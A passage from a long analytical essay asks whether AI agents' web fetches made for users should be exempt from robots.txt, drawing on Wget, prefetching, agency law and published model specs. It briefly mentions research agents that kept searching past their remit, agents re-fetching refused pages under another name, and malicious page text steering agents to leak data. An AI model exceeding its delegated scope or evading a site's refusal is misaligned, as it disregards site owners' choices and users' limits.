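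Vendors don't consistently exempt their other programs from robots.txt when a person supplies the exact address. When someone shares a link on Facebook, Instagram or Messenger, Meta's FacebookExternalHit gathers the page's title, description and thumbnail, and it can do so immediately. Meta says this program might bypass robots.txt for security and integrity checks, but names no other exception. Google Messages also fetches links shared in chats, and Google lists it among the fetchers that generally ignore robots.txt. OpenAI's OAI-AdsBot visits only pages that advertisers submit, but OpenAI claims no exemption for it.

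One possible limit is that the fetch must happen soon after the user's request. Akamai, which like Cloudflare delivers and protects websites, defines AI fetchers as programs that get specific pages "in real time" for specific requests, and it puts autonomous agents in a separate category. Perplexity also stresses that its fetches happen in real time. Fetches for a pasted address, a named site or an open question easily meet this limit, and fan-out meets it if a few minutes count as real time.

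Counting a fetch as user-initiated only if it comes soon after the user's request would split a long unattended task in two. The agent's first fetches would qualify and those made hours later would not, though they all belong to one job and may even go to the same site. It's hard to see why robots.txt should apply only to the later ones. The test also wouldn't keep crawls out, since a crawler can request its first page within a second of an engineer's command.

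Defenders would probably do better to drop this limit. People have always been able to tell software to download something overnight, and the files are still theirs even though they were asleep. Feedfetcher also supports the defenders, though one company's policy may not count for much as a precedent. But without the limit, they need something other than time to distinguish an overnight download from an overnight crawl.

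Perplexity's phrase about a person who "requests something specific" suggests specificity as the test for a user-initiated fetch, but a specific request can still be a request for a crawl. A program that carried out "Save every article this newspaper has published since 2010" would clearly be a crawler. Requiring the request to specify the address would rightly exclude this example, but it would also exclude the restaurant question and nearly everything else for which vendors now want the exemption.

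Perplexity's better version of this limit is that its agents fetch only what they need to fulfil the request. Unlike a crawler building an index, an agent has a particular question to answer and so, at least in principle, a natural stopping point. In practice the model decides what it needs, and Anthropic's early research agents kept searching after they had enough. A limit that the agent applies to itself still has some value, but a site owner can't check whether the agent follows it.

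A third possibility is that a fetch counts as user-initiated only if someone is waiting for the answer. This makes the agent's visit most like a browser's. If the site refuses, a person at a screen doesn't get the answer, and this is mostly why Perplexity's examples, such as people researching a medical condition or comparing products, are persuasive. The first four cases meet this condition.

Waiting for a result shows that a person wants it soon, but not that anyone is directing the fetches. Someone may watch a progress bar for five minutes while an agent opens hundreds of pages, with no more control over each one than an engineer watching a crawl. And a user who pastes a link and then walks away isn't strictly waiting, but it would be odd if walking away changed the status of the fetch.

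### The standing task on its 200th morning

By its 200th morning, at five pages a run, the household's standing task has opened 1,000 pages. The request is more than six months old, and a timer started this morning's run. The household named no site, and no answer can complete the request because a new rebate may always appear tomorrow. Nobody is waiting for the results, and the household may have installed its heat pump in the spring and forgotten the task.

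This fetch falls outside all three limits. If the household had instead asked the assistant to watch one rebate page, the fetch would at least have had a specific address, as Feedfetcher's fetches do. A task that starts when an email arrives is an even stranger case, because the human act closest in time to the fetch is the sender's, and the sender didn't ask for anything.

The defenders' best reply is to give up all three limits and classify a fetch by whom the software works for. Cloudflare, Perplexity's opponent in 2025, has drawn this distinction clearly. Its *The age of agents* contrasts a bot that operates for a single company with an agent that someone has asked to book the best round-trip flight to New York next month, and argues that the agent operates on behalf of the end user. On this view, an engineer's crawl is automatic because it fills the vendor's index, while the household's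 standing task is still user-initiated on the 200th morning because it runs for the household.

This may well be a sensible place to draw a line, but it no longer separates automatic fetches from other ones. A script that saves a weather page at dawn works only for the person who wrote it, yet it is clearly automatic. Koster made no exception for scripts like this.

The argument therefore doesn't cover the standing task on either reading of "automatic". If the word keeps its ordinary meaning, the standing task is automatic and premise 2 is false of it. If it means "on the vendor's own account", premise 2 is true of the standing task, provided that the fetch really serves only the household. But premise 1 is about automated clients in the standard's sense, so the conclusion no longer follows from the two premises. The later fetches of an unattended long task have much the same problem.

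Premise 2 is much more defensible when a person has just asked and is waiting for the reply, as in the cases of the pasted address, the named site, the open question and fan-out. A user who pastes an address has asked for that page. In the fan-out case, the user asked for an answer about heat pumps, not for any of the 90 pages in particular, so the claim that the request set off all 90 fetches depends on premise 3.

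## Whether it matters who picked the address

The household named none of the 90 pages the agent opened for its heat-pump question. Premise 3 of the vendors' argument is that a page the agent found by searching has the same status as one whose address the user pasted in. People don't choose most of what their browsers fetch either, which makes the premise more plausible.

### What people already leave to software

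Someone who looks up rebates by hand usually clicks on one of the first few search results, knowing little more about each page than its title and a line or two of text. A search engine compiled and ordered those results, and the agent works from the same sort of list. If the agent's fetches count as automatic because a ranking algorithm produced the list, then much of ordinary browsing is automatic too.

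Browsers also load images, scripts and fonts whose addresses nobody typed or clicked, sometimes from servers the user has never heard of. Koster's *The Web Robots FAQ* makes an exception only for inline images, but people don't consider a browser a robot for loading fonts either.

A commenter on Techdirt's *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My*, an article by the policy consultant Alex Kozak, points out that the server does the same work, serving one page, whether a reader opens the page and pastes the text into an analysis tool or the tool fetches the page directly. Peek (2022) made the same point to W3C, a web standards organisation, about its link checker, which reads a page and tests whether its links still work. When robots.txt ruled out a link, he got a message to check it manually. Since a manual check would access the file anyway, he suggested that the checker should do it.

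Probably the best argument for premise 3 is that a user who asks for an answer is also, arguably, asking for whatever reading it requires. Someone who asks which heat pump would cost least after rebates can't name the right pages, because finding them is most of the job. If users had to supply the addresses themselves, the assistant could help only people who had already done much of the research.

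### What the user never judged

Someone who chooses a page judges it first, however quickly. They might skip an installer's blog because it looks like advertising and open the energy office's page because they trust it. A participant in Wikimedia's *Disable Chrome Private Prefetch Proxy* (2024), a discussion among the engineers who run Wikipedia's servers, describes a user who clicks the second search result because they trust that site. In this example, the browser has also fetched the fourth result, from a "shady" site the user never chose to visit.

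The time it takes a person to choose a page is a better reason for a site's owner to care who picked it than the person's judgement is, since a visitor who chose carelessly is still a visitor. A person has to look through the results, pick one and read it before picking another, which limits how many pages even a keen researcher can open in an hour. Software that picks its own pages has no such limit, which is what made early crawlers a burden. An early web FAQ, *Hey, I know, I'll write a WWW-exploring robot! Why not?*, warned that simple robots could bring a server down within minutes.

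Peek's argument compares single fetches, so it leaves out all the fetches that nobody would have bothered to make by hand. One manual check puts as much load on the server as one automatic check, but if the checker leaves blocked links to people, they will probably check only the few they care about.

Kozak also defines a crawler partly by how it selects addresses. He writes that people have long understood crawlers as systems that access addresses in bulk and pick the next one by "a predetermined method written in code". A language model's choice isn't predetermined in quite that way, and an agent that opens two pages isn't working in bulk. Kozak concludes that the standard may need to expand to cover user-directed agents, or they may need their own rules. But a model's choices take no more of a person's time than a coded rule's do, so an agent could easily fetch pages in bulk too.

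### Wget's rule for recursive downloads

Wget, a command-line download tool, treats a page the user named differently from pages the program found. Two commands show the difference:

```
wget www.example.com/rebates.html
wget -r www.example.com/
```

The first downloads one page and ignores robots.txt. The second downloads recursively, fetching the front page, then the pages it links to, and so on. According to *Robot Exclusion*, a chapter of the current Wget manual from GNU, the free-software project behind Wget, the program requests robots.txt after fetching the front page, and only if it finds more to download from the same server. It then follows the file for the rest of the download. An older GNU manual says the check applies "never for the first page".

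GNU's reason for this rule is that Wget can download large parts of a site "without the user's intervention to download an individual page", although the current manual says it isn't a robot in the strictest sense. The older manual had the same rule but said outright that Wget counts as a robot because it can traverse the web.

Wget's handling of recursive downloads weighs against premise 3. The same person runs both commands on the same computer, and with the second they ask for the whole site. That request is more explicit than the household's was for any of its 90 pages. Wget still checks robots.txt during a recursive download, which it would have no reason to do if asking for a result meant asking for every fetch it takes.

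Users can turn off Wget's robots.txt check, but they have to find the setting and decide to change it. GNU offers the setting to anyone who knows what they are doing and "really really" wants to use it, so defenders of the premise could argue that the user has the final say. However, someone who asks ChatGPT about heat pumps makes no decision about robots.txt and may never have heard of it.

They could also say that Wget is indiscriminate. The manual's example of harm is a site with a slow script that converts documentation files for readers. The script can handle people viewing an occasional file, but a recursive download requests every file and overloads the server without giving the user anything useful. An agent that reads a page and opens the two links that matter behaves more like those readers. This is a fair distinction, although GNU bases the rule on the lack of human intervention,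 and Wget checks robots.txt from the second page onwards, however few pages follow. The precedent is therefore fairly clear for links an agent follows, but less so for pages it picks from search results, since Wget doesn't search.

### Offline bookmarks and link checkers

Microsoft applied much the same rule to a browser. Internet Explorer 5 let users save a bookmarked page for offline reading, include the pages it linked to and set a schedule for updates. Microsoft's *Enhancing Offline Favorites* told site owners how to keep the browser from collecting linked pages, with a robots.txt rule for either MSIECrawler or the asterisk group. It said the asterisk would exclude "all automated crawling robots (including Internet Explorer)". So Microsoft counted its own browser as a robot when it followed links by itself, even though it ran on the user's machine and the user had chosen to include linked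 pages. The website How To Create used such a rule and told visitors that they could save the current page but not the pages it linked to.

W3C's link checker ignored robots.txt at first. Its developer, Haas (2000), explained that it was built for W3C's own site and made only a few requests elsewhere, but said compliance might make sense now that people were using it on other sites. On 2 April 2004, Prodoehl (2004) quoted a site owner who had banned the checker for ignoring robots.txt. Less than three weeks later, W3C (2004) documented a version that obeyed it. The checker became stricter than Wget. According to W3C's *About this service*, it won't fetch even the page the user submits if robots.txt disallows it.

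This practice wasn't universal. MetaProducts, which made a program for downloading websites to read offline, told a customer that its users hadn't asked for robots.txt support, though it offered to build a version that had it. But Wget, Internet Explorer and the link checker all applied robots.txt to pages they reached by following links while working for a particular user.

### Fetching a page before anyone clicks

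Prefetching resembles an agent's use of search results more closely. A browser that prefetches loads a page in advance so that it appears at once if the user clicks on it. In Mozilla's version, the author of the current page marked which pages to load. Willison (2002) objected in *Mozilla prefetching* that a page marked as "next" isn't necessarily where the user will go. Metcalfe (2005) complained that Fasterfox, a Firefox extension, loaded every link on the page, whether or not the page's author had marked it. According to Skatter's *How To Block Fasterfox Requests*, Fasterfox began checking robots.txt in version 1.0.3, so site owners could block it by name.

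In 2008, the anti-virus company AVG did something similar with search results. Its LinkScanner opened every address on a user's results page to check for malware before the user clicked anything, according to The Register's *AVG disguises fake traffic as IE6* (2008). One site owner estimated that the scanner's visits outnumbered real clicks by nearly ten to one. Virus Bulletin's *LinkScanner could be behind surge in web traffic* (2008) noted that the scanner imitated a visit by a real user. After site owners complained, AVG announced a fix in July, as BetaNews' *Fix for free anti-virus generating fake traffic* (2008) reported. Under premise 3, it would not have mattered that software picked these addresses, since it was protecting the person who ran the search, but the site owners evidently thought it did matter.

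Google doesn't apply robots.txt to Chrome's prefetching of search results, but it gives sites another way to refuse. *Private prefetch proxy in Chrome*, by Hempenius, Baheux and Buettner, explains that the browser loads some top-ranked results in advance through a Google proxy, and that a header marks each request as a prefetch. Google's *Traffic Advice*, a draft specification, describes a file "analogous to robots.txt" in which a site can refuse or limit such requests. The draft distinguishes prefetch requests from "direct user traffic", even though the user's browser starts them and the user may open the page a second later.

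Hempenius and colleagues report that prefetching typically adds less than 2% to a site's page requests. Wikimedia still refused prefetching on all its sites in May 2024, because most of the prefetched pages went unused and they distorted its readership figures. The comparison with agents isn't exact, since an agent reads most or all of the pages it opens. But Google distinguishes prefetches of pages a user may want from requests for pages the user has chosen, and it lets sites treat the two differently. It makes no such distinction between the pages a user gives to Google-Agent and the pages the agent finds.

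### Three tests for the source of an address

If the source of an address matters, the exemption for user-initiated fetches needs a rule about which sources count. There are at least three candidates:

- **Address test:** a fetch is user-initiated if the user supplied the exact address of the page.
- **Site test:** a fetch is user-initiated if the user named the website that the page is on.
- **Link test:** a fetch is user-initiated if its address didn't come from a page that the agent had already fetched. Addresses from the user or from a list of search results pass.

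Under each test, images and scripts have the same status as the page that contains them, and a redirect has the status of the address that led to it. Otherwise a pasted link would stop being user-initiated as soon as its page loaded a picture. The household's six requests come out as follows:

| Case | Address test | Site test | Link test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted address (1 page) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
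| Named site (3 pages) | Fails | Passes | Passes for pages found by searching; fails for pages reached through the site's links |
| Open question (2 pages) | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Fan-out (90 pages) | Fails for all 90 | Fails for all 90 | Passes for 30 search results; fails for 60 linked pages |
| Unattended long task | Fails, except for addresses the user supplied | Fails, except on sites the user named | Passes for search results at any hour; fails for followed links |
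| Standing task (1,825 pages a year) | Fails, unless the user gave an address to watch | Fails, unless the user named a site to watch | Passes for all 1,825 if they come straight from search results |

The address test fits Perplexity's defence from 2024, when a spokesperson quoted by Techdirt compared the company's fetches to a user visiting a page, copying the text and pasting it into the system. A vendor could apply the test without much trouble. Anthropic, for example, already needs to know where each address came from to apply its rule against addresses that Claude made up.

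The address test excludes some pages that the user clearly chose. Anthropic describes users who name a particular article or pricing page without giving its address, so Claude has to search for it. Someone who asks for the energy office's current rebate form has chosen a page as surely as someone who pastes the link. Anyone who favours the test because the user exercises judgement in naming a page should want both fetches to pass. The test could accept any description that fits only one page, but then "the best page about heat-pump rebates" might qualify, and the agent would again be choosing the page.

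The test is also too lenient about quantity. A user could export 5,000 addresses from a site's own index and paste them all in, and every fetch would pass. Many people who want to exempt a single pasted link would hesitate to exempt all 5,000.

The site test works well when the household asks what the energy office's website says about heat pumps. But a request to "read everything on the energy office's website" passes too, and that is the kind of recursive download for which Wget checks robots.txt. The test also works badly for large platforms, since a user who mentions Wikipedia has named a site with millions of pages. Vendors wouldn't want it either, because it excludes open questions that name no site, which are an ordinary use of an AI assistant.

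The link test would suit vendors best, and it has some support in the precedents because it excludes the link-following for which Wget and Internet Explorer used robots.txt. But it has little to do with the user's choices. The standing task would pass even if it opened five search results every morning for years, and LinkScanner's visits to every result on the page would pass too. An agent that opened the energy office's front page and clicked on "Rebates" would fail, although the user would have done the same.

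An agent could also evade the link test by searching for the linked page's title and opening the page from the results. There is little difference between following a link and searching anyway, because the search engine's crawler will often have found the page by following links.

### Approved lists and pages of links

An agent could ask the user to approve its choices before it opens anything. Suppose it shows the household a list of 40 pages. The household didn't supply the addresses, but people don't supply the addresses in search results either, and clicking on a result is clearly a choice. So approving a page can amount to picking it, and the address test would have to count selecting an address as well as typing one.

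Whether approving an agent's list of addresses amounts to choosing them depends on how the user approves it. Ticking five of ten titled results is much like clicking on them, while pressing "Approve all" under 40 bare addresses adds little to the original request. *AI agent link safety*, a post on gend.co's company blog about OpenAI's safeguards, similarly says that lists of trusted sites create friction that users learn to ignore. Internet Explorer's users also gave a kind of bulk approval when they ticked the box to save linked pages, but Microsoft still let sites refuse those fetches through robots.txt.

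A harder case is a user who pastes the address of a page with 50 links and says "read these". Of the 51 fetches, only the one for the pasted address passes the address test or the link test. The site test also allows any links that stay on the same site. If the user had copied the 50 links into the chat, all the fetches would pass the address test. The user would want the same pages and the sites would receive the same requests, so it seems arbitrary for the result to depend on whether the user pasted the links.

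If the user wrote the list or has read through it, pointing to it is about as good as naming each page. If not, whoever wrote the list chose the pages, and may have added a few since the user last looked. The vendor usually can't tell which case applies. Wget in recursive mode and Internet Explorer's offline bookmarks both applied robots.txt to the linked pages, whoever had chosen them. That is crude, but a user who badly wants a blocked page can still open it in a browser.

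### An address from a page the user never saw

Suppose one of the 30 search results in the fan-out is an installer's page that says "see our full price list", and the agent opens the list. The user chose neither page. The fetch fails the address test and the link test, and it fails the site test unless the user named the installer's website.

A person who follows a stranger's link sees it and decides whether to click on it. Defenders could point out that people do this all the time, but here the installer suggested the address and the agent accepted it, so the user contributed only the original question about heat pumps.

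Vendors are already wary of some of these addresses, because malicious text on a page could use them to leak private data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes safeguards against this. According to gend.co, ChatGPT automatically loads an address if an independent web index shows it is already public. Otherwise, ChatGPT may warn the user, who can choose whether to proceed.

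These safeguards are meant to protect the user's data, and they allow any public address, whoever picked it, so they don't show that robots.txt should apply. But they are based on the assumption that whoever wrote a page the user has never seen can influence where the agent goes next. Premise 3 requires treating that influence as irrelevant for the 60 linked pages in the fan-out, contrary to the practice of Wget and Internet Explorer. The premise is easier to defend for the 30 search results, where the agent is at least choosing from the kind of list that people use themselves.

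## How much a user's request delegates

Even if premise 3 holds, and it makes no difference that the agent picked all 90 pages itself, the vendors still need premise 4, that people may have software do what they could do by hand and that the software has the same standing with the site as they do. The household could have opened any of the 90 pages in a browser, and robots.txt would not have applied. If its agent has the same standing, robots.txt doesn't apply to the agent's visits either.

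Saying that a user's request "covers" the fetches an agent chooses itself implies both that the user gave the agent authority to make them and that the site permits them. A household that tells a plumber to do whatever it takes to fix the boiler gives him authority to drain the system or cut through a pipe. He still can't take the neighbour's ladder unless the neighbour agrees, however broad the household's instructions are.

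This difference is easy to overlook on the open web because most sites let anyone read their public pages, so an agent with authority to read a page usually has permission too. When a site turns some visitors away, an agent can have authority without permission, and a vendor needs the exemption only in those cases.

### Implied authority

The law of agency, which covers people (agents) who act for other people (principals), defines fairly precisely what an instruction authorizes. The usual reference in the United States is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law. Under section 2.01, excerpted in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agents have actual authority for an act if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants them to do it.

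Principals rarely spell out every step, so Section 2.02 extends an agent's authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a chapter of a free law textbook, calls this implied authority. In one of its examples, someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf but may not sell a house. In another, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase contract, but not one to which the seller has added a waiver of Paul's right to a trial over an unrelated childhood grievance.

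The standard is what a reasonable person in the agent's position would conclude, given the context and anything the agent has been put on notice of. It doesn't require the principal to have chosen each step, or even to know about it. On this account the vendors are right about most of what happens in the six cases:

| Case | What the request authorises | Where a fetch stops being incidental |
|---|---|---|
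| Pasted address | That page, expressly | Other pages that the summary doesn't need |
| Named site | Pages on the site that bear on the question | Unrelated parts of the site |
| Open question | A search, and enough results to answer | Further reading once the answer is clear |
| Fan-out | Searches on each part of the question, and links that help to answer it | Links that have drifted off the subject; searches that keep failing |
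| Unattended long task | Research on rebates and installers, and on the application forms | Submitting a form when the household asked for a draft |
| Standing task | A search each morning while the household still wants to know | Mornings after the agent has reason to think it doesn't |

The number of fetches doesn't by itself determine whether the user authorised them. A driver making a delivery across the country stops for petrol many times, and every stop is incidental to the delivery. If each of the 90 pages helps to establish which heat pump would cost least, the household has authorised all 90. But the endless searches of Anthropic's early research agents went beyond any reasonable reading of the request.

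Some fetches also do more than read. An installer's website might show its prices only to visitors who enter an address and phone number. An agent that fills in the form exposes the household to sales calls and is in much the same position as Adam with the extra clause.

The unattended task also uses subagents. Under section 3.15, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so, and it remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The household may never have heard of subagents, but it arguably gave that authority by choosing a product that works through them. A harder problem is that the lead agent may describe the job wrongly. If the household asked about local installers and the lead agent wrote "collect installers' prices nationwide", a subagent following that instruction would make hundreds of fetches that the household never authorised.

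Under section 3.09, authority for the standing task ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. If the household asked the same assistant in April how to maintain its new heat pump, the searches in May are unauthorised. If it never mentioned the new heat pump, they are probably still authorised. The fetch on the 200th morning can therefore be both automatic and authorised, which is another reason to keep the second premise separate from the fourth.

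### How well agency law fits software

Strictly speaking, this law does not apply to the AI agent, because Section 1.01 defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on the subject, writes that a computer program "cannot be an agent, even when serving an intermediary function".

Scholars who write about AI agents mostly use the questions agency law asks without claiming that its rules apply. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that applying the law directly is not the best way to understand AI agents. They treat it as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and the harms include agents that exceed their authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) similarly examines how insights from agency law could improve alignment training (the training that shapes a model's behaviour), without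 arguing that AI agents should be legal persons.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses economics and agency law to identify problems of information asymmetry, discretionary authority and loyalty. Kolt also doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale. The household, for example, would notice if a human assistant spent three days on a question about rebates, but it has no practical way to supervise 90 fetches in a few minutes.

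It is also unclear who the principal is. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, describes a proposal to identify the principal by level of involvement, supervisory power and ability to control the agent's actions directly. The household set the task, but the vendor wrote the agent's standing instructions, capped its searches and can switch it off. By that test, the vendor qualifies as the principal at least as well as the household does, and under premise 4 the software would then inherit the standing of an AI company. The same review cautions that this scholarship relies heavily on the common law and leaves out civil law and other traditions.

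These doubts are real, but implied authority still seems a good description of what people mean when they hand over a task. The analogy supports premise 4 less on the question of permission. Agency law is largely about when an agent's acts bind the principal. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a typical dispute, about whether terms printed on packages of shingles bound homeowners whose roofers had ordered, opened and installed the shingles. If a vendor wants the agent's visit to count as the household's own, someone will probably ask whether the site's terms now bind the household.

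Agency law also limits what people can do through others. Under Section 3.04, if an act is not delegable, an agent's performance of it doesn't count as the principal's. For example, a person can't have a friend take a driving test for them, even with written authorization.

### An assistant at the shop door

Suppose, following Perplexity's comparison, that the household sends a human assistant to a particular shop to find out what a heat pump costs. The household has explicitly and fully authorized the errand. But the shopkeeper doesn't know who sent the assistant and has no reason to care. The shop admits anyone who behaves like a customer, even a passer-by with no errand, so the assistant's permission to enter comes from the shop and isn't inherited from the household.

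Now the household asks the assistant to find a shop. This changes the assistant's authority by giving it discretion, which it could misuse by driving to a shop 200 miles away. For the shop, the visit is the same, since one visitor still comes in, looks at a price tag and leaves. Premise 3 therefore looks right about permission for a single visit, regardless of the result under the tests based on the source of the address.

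Next the household wants forty assistants sent out at once, one to each of forty shops. A human assistant ought to check before hiring 39 colleagues, because the household would have to pay them. Extra software assistants cost almost nothing, so it is easier to infer that the household has authorized them. Each shop still sees one visitor, but if every household in town does the same, the shops fill up with assistants who read price tags and leave. The shopkeepers left their doors open when a visit took an afternoon, which limited the number of visitors. They still permit visits, but they now have a reason to reconsider. The assistants are also no longer doing only what the household could do by hand, since no household could visit forty shops in five minutes.

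Finally, one shop puts up a sign: "Customers welcome. No assistants." The household may still go in. If it tells its assistant to go in, the assistant has as much authority from the household as it had at the start, but it no longer has the shop's permission.

If assistants had the same standing as their employers, the sign could have no effect, because every assistant is sent by someone the shop would admit. Premise 4 implies that a shop that admits customers must also admit anyone they send. Some people may welcome that conclusion, but they need an argument about what shops owe their customers, and the household's instructions to its assistant can't provide one.

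A server that returns a page to ChatGPT-User hasn't thereby given the owner's permission, because servers answer requests automatically. A vendor might argue that the site supplied the page despite its own robots.txt rule, and that the robots.txt standard itself says such rules are not a form of access authorization. This argument has some force, especially if the site's only rule is an old one under `User-agent: *`.

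### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Two developers have published long documents on how they want their models to behave, and both distinguish what the user wants from what other people are owed. One is OpenAI's Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the 29 October 2026 version, says that models need to understand human intentions to exercise good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. This is close to implied authority. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

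The current Spec holds agents to the limits they have agreed with the user. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a model planning a business trip to London, which first proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. The model may not exceed either, even if doing so would serve the user.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already contained the same example and explains how such a scope should work. The scope defines which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent has to stop and ask. It must include a shutdown timer, after which the agent does nothing until the user confirms a new scope. Subagents have to operate under the same scope as the agent that started them. In the household's standing task, a timer would eventually have made the assistant ask whether anyone still wanted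 the searches. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

In 2025, OpenAI's rule on controlling side effects was at root level, where no user could override it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version makes it a user-level principle, and users can explicitly override principles at that level. A user's "go ahead" therefore carries more weight with the model than it did a year earlier.

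The side-effects rule covers site owners only indirectly. In the 2025 version, OpenAI told the model to favour approaches that are minimally disruptive "to the user, as well as non-users", which includes site owners. But its examples of side effects include an ordinary request to read a web page only when the request contains sensitive user data, where the concern is leaking that data. Ninety requests that leak nothing would not obviously count as a side effect.

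Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* deals more fully with third parties. It distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude should follow within limits, from people who can't give Claude orders but whose interests still deserve weight. A user's request should be "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", and users have a right to make decisions within their own life and purview, which presumably doesn't include someone else's web server.

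Two other Anthropic passages are relevant to web fetches, although Anthropic doesn't apply them to robots.txt. In one, it says Claude should treat instructions in search results and documents as information, which would include a line on a web page telling AI agents to leave. In the other, it compares Claude to a contractor who builds what the client wants but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. Together, these passages suggest that Claude should consider the site owner's wishes but need not obey the notice as an order.

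Anthropic also holds "uninstructed" behaviour, which rests on Claude's own judgment, to a higher standard than behaviour somebody explicitly requested. If that applies to fetches, Claude needs a better justification for fetching a page it picked than for fetching one whose address the user pasted in. This conflicts with premise 3, though Anthropic had much more serious harms in mind.

### What an agent should do when a site refuses

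An agent answering the household's open question should normally try another source if a site refuses its request. The household wants to know how large the rebate is, and its utility company may publish the same figure as the energy office. The agent has the authority to switch sources, and doing so respects the site's decision.

Fetching the refused page again under another name or through the user's own browser is different, because the owner has already said no. Reading a stored copy is less clear-cut. It sends the site no request, so an owner who was worried about load has no reason to object, but one who didn't want AI systems to use the text still does.

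If there is no substitute, as when the user has pasted a web address and wants that article, the agent should stop and say so. Clubic describes a comparable case in the current Model Spec. A user tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, and customer service replies that it makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to report that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

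Asking the user makes sense when they can help, since they could open the page in their own browser and paste in the text, or might know a better source. But asking about every refusal would be tiresome. If one in ten of the 90 pages were closed to the agent, it would interrupt the household nine times over a question about heat pumps. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a scope requiring confirmation for trivial actions could get people used to approving everything, and Anthropic lists needless check-ins on simple tasks among the ways Claude can be unhelpful. It would be better for the agent to continue with other sources and end its answer with a list of the sites that refused it, so that the household can see what the answer leaves out.

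If the agent asks whether to ignore a site's refusal and the user says "go ahead", the user has clearly authorized the fetch. This may also shift some of the blame from the vendor to the user. The user's approval doesn't change the site's position, because its refusal made no exception for users who insist.

The user's answer could matter to the site in two situations. First, the owner might admit agents only for pages that a user has expressly requested, and the user's instruction would meet that condition. Second, the site might have only an old asterisk rule. If the user chooses the page after the agent asks, the fetch is more like a visit with a browser, and the vendor has a better case that the rule doesn't apply. Neither argument works against a rule that names ChatGPT-User.

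### The user's freedom to choose software

A better argument for premise 4 than inheritance is that a site gains some control over how people read if it can refuse the software they have chosen. Few people would accept a newspaper that turned away screen readers, or served its articles only to browsers without a translation feature. Similarly, OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users and sets the goal of maximising their ability to use and customise it as they need.

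The argument is most persuasive for people who have no good alternative, such as those who can't operate a browser without help. It is also persuasive when the user pastes an address, because the user has chosen the page and the agent affects how they read it. Once a page has reached someone's computer, the site's owner has little claim to decide whether that person enlarges the text, translates it or has software summarise it.

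This argument is weaker for the fan-out. Nobody in the household was going to read most of the 90 pages, so a refusal mainly affects what the agent reads. The household may get a worse answer from the agent's research, but it can still read the refused page itself as freely as before.

More fundamentally, the argument gives owners a reason to grant permission but doesn't show that they have granted it. Suppose a disabled customer needs a helper to get around the shop that bars assistants. The shop ought to let the helper in, and the law may well require it to. The shop owes this to the customer whether or not the customer has given the helper a shopping list.

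A compromise could let sites limit how fast visitors fetch pages but not discriminate between kinds of software. This would protect a reader's choice of tools and still stop a crawler from overloading a server. However, an agent that opens one page on each of forty sites would stay within any such limit, and an owner who didn't want to serve automated visitors would have no way to say so. Koster accepted that preference as a reason in 1994, and how one judges the compromise probably depends on whether one thinks it was ever a good reason.

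### Delegation that a site could check

A site currently can't see the user's request, so it has to trust the vendor about whether there is a user and what the task covers. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a service to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has granted it the permissions it needs.

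Their scheme extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let people give an application access to an online calendar. The user issues the agent a credential. The credential identifies them both, lists what the agent may do and under what restrictions, and is cryptographically signed to make it hard to forge. Signed requests like those from ChatGPT's cloud browser identify the vendor's product. This credential would also connect the visit to a person and a task.

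South and colleagues point out that current limits are one-sided. A user can put restrictions in a prompt, and a vendor can block certain sites, but neither measure lets the service know that an agent is visiting. In their example, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to do whatever a physician can and gives it a patient's full records, including a video that the agent can't process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the physician overlooks the standard caveat. If the credential had included the agent's limitations, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

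The household's credential might authorize the agent to read up to 100 pages about heat pumps and rebates before six o'clock, but not to submit anything. With this information, the energy office could make distinctions that robots.txt doesn't allow, such as admitting agents that come for a page the user named and turning away those with open-ended tasks.

The credential would be only as precise as the request it is based on. South and colleagues outline a method for turning permissions in ordinary language into rules that a computer can enforce. The method would work well for a spending limit. But a household that asks which heat pump would cost least can't say in advance which pages the agent will need. A credential for "whatever is needed to answer" would be valid, but the site's operator would learn almost nothing from it.

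Privacy is a more serious problem for ordinary reading. The credential must be linked to the issuer's digital identity, for example through an email account. People who look up an illness in a browser don't normally identify themselves to every site they open, and they might reasonably refuse to do so through an agent. South and colleagues designed the scheme mainly for personal accounts, purchases and sensitive data, and they accept that an agent searching the web for information "may not need any authorization".

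They also let the service decide whether to admit an agent. In one of their examples, social media platforms that must check users' ages might shut out AI agents in the process. The credentials used in authenticated delegation would give a platform better grounds to admit agents that act for verified users, but the platform could still refuse them.

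## Whether the fetch serves only the person who asked

A signed credential would tie an agent's visit to one person and one task. The vendors assume a similar tie in their four premises, where a person asks, the agent fetches a page, and that person benefits. If the vendor keeps the page and uses it to answer other people, the fetch serves more people than the one whose request is supposed to exempt it.

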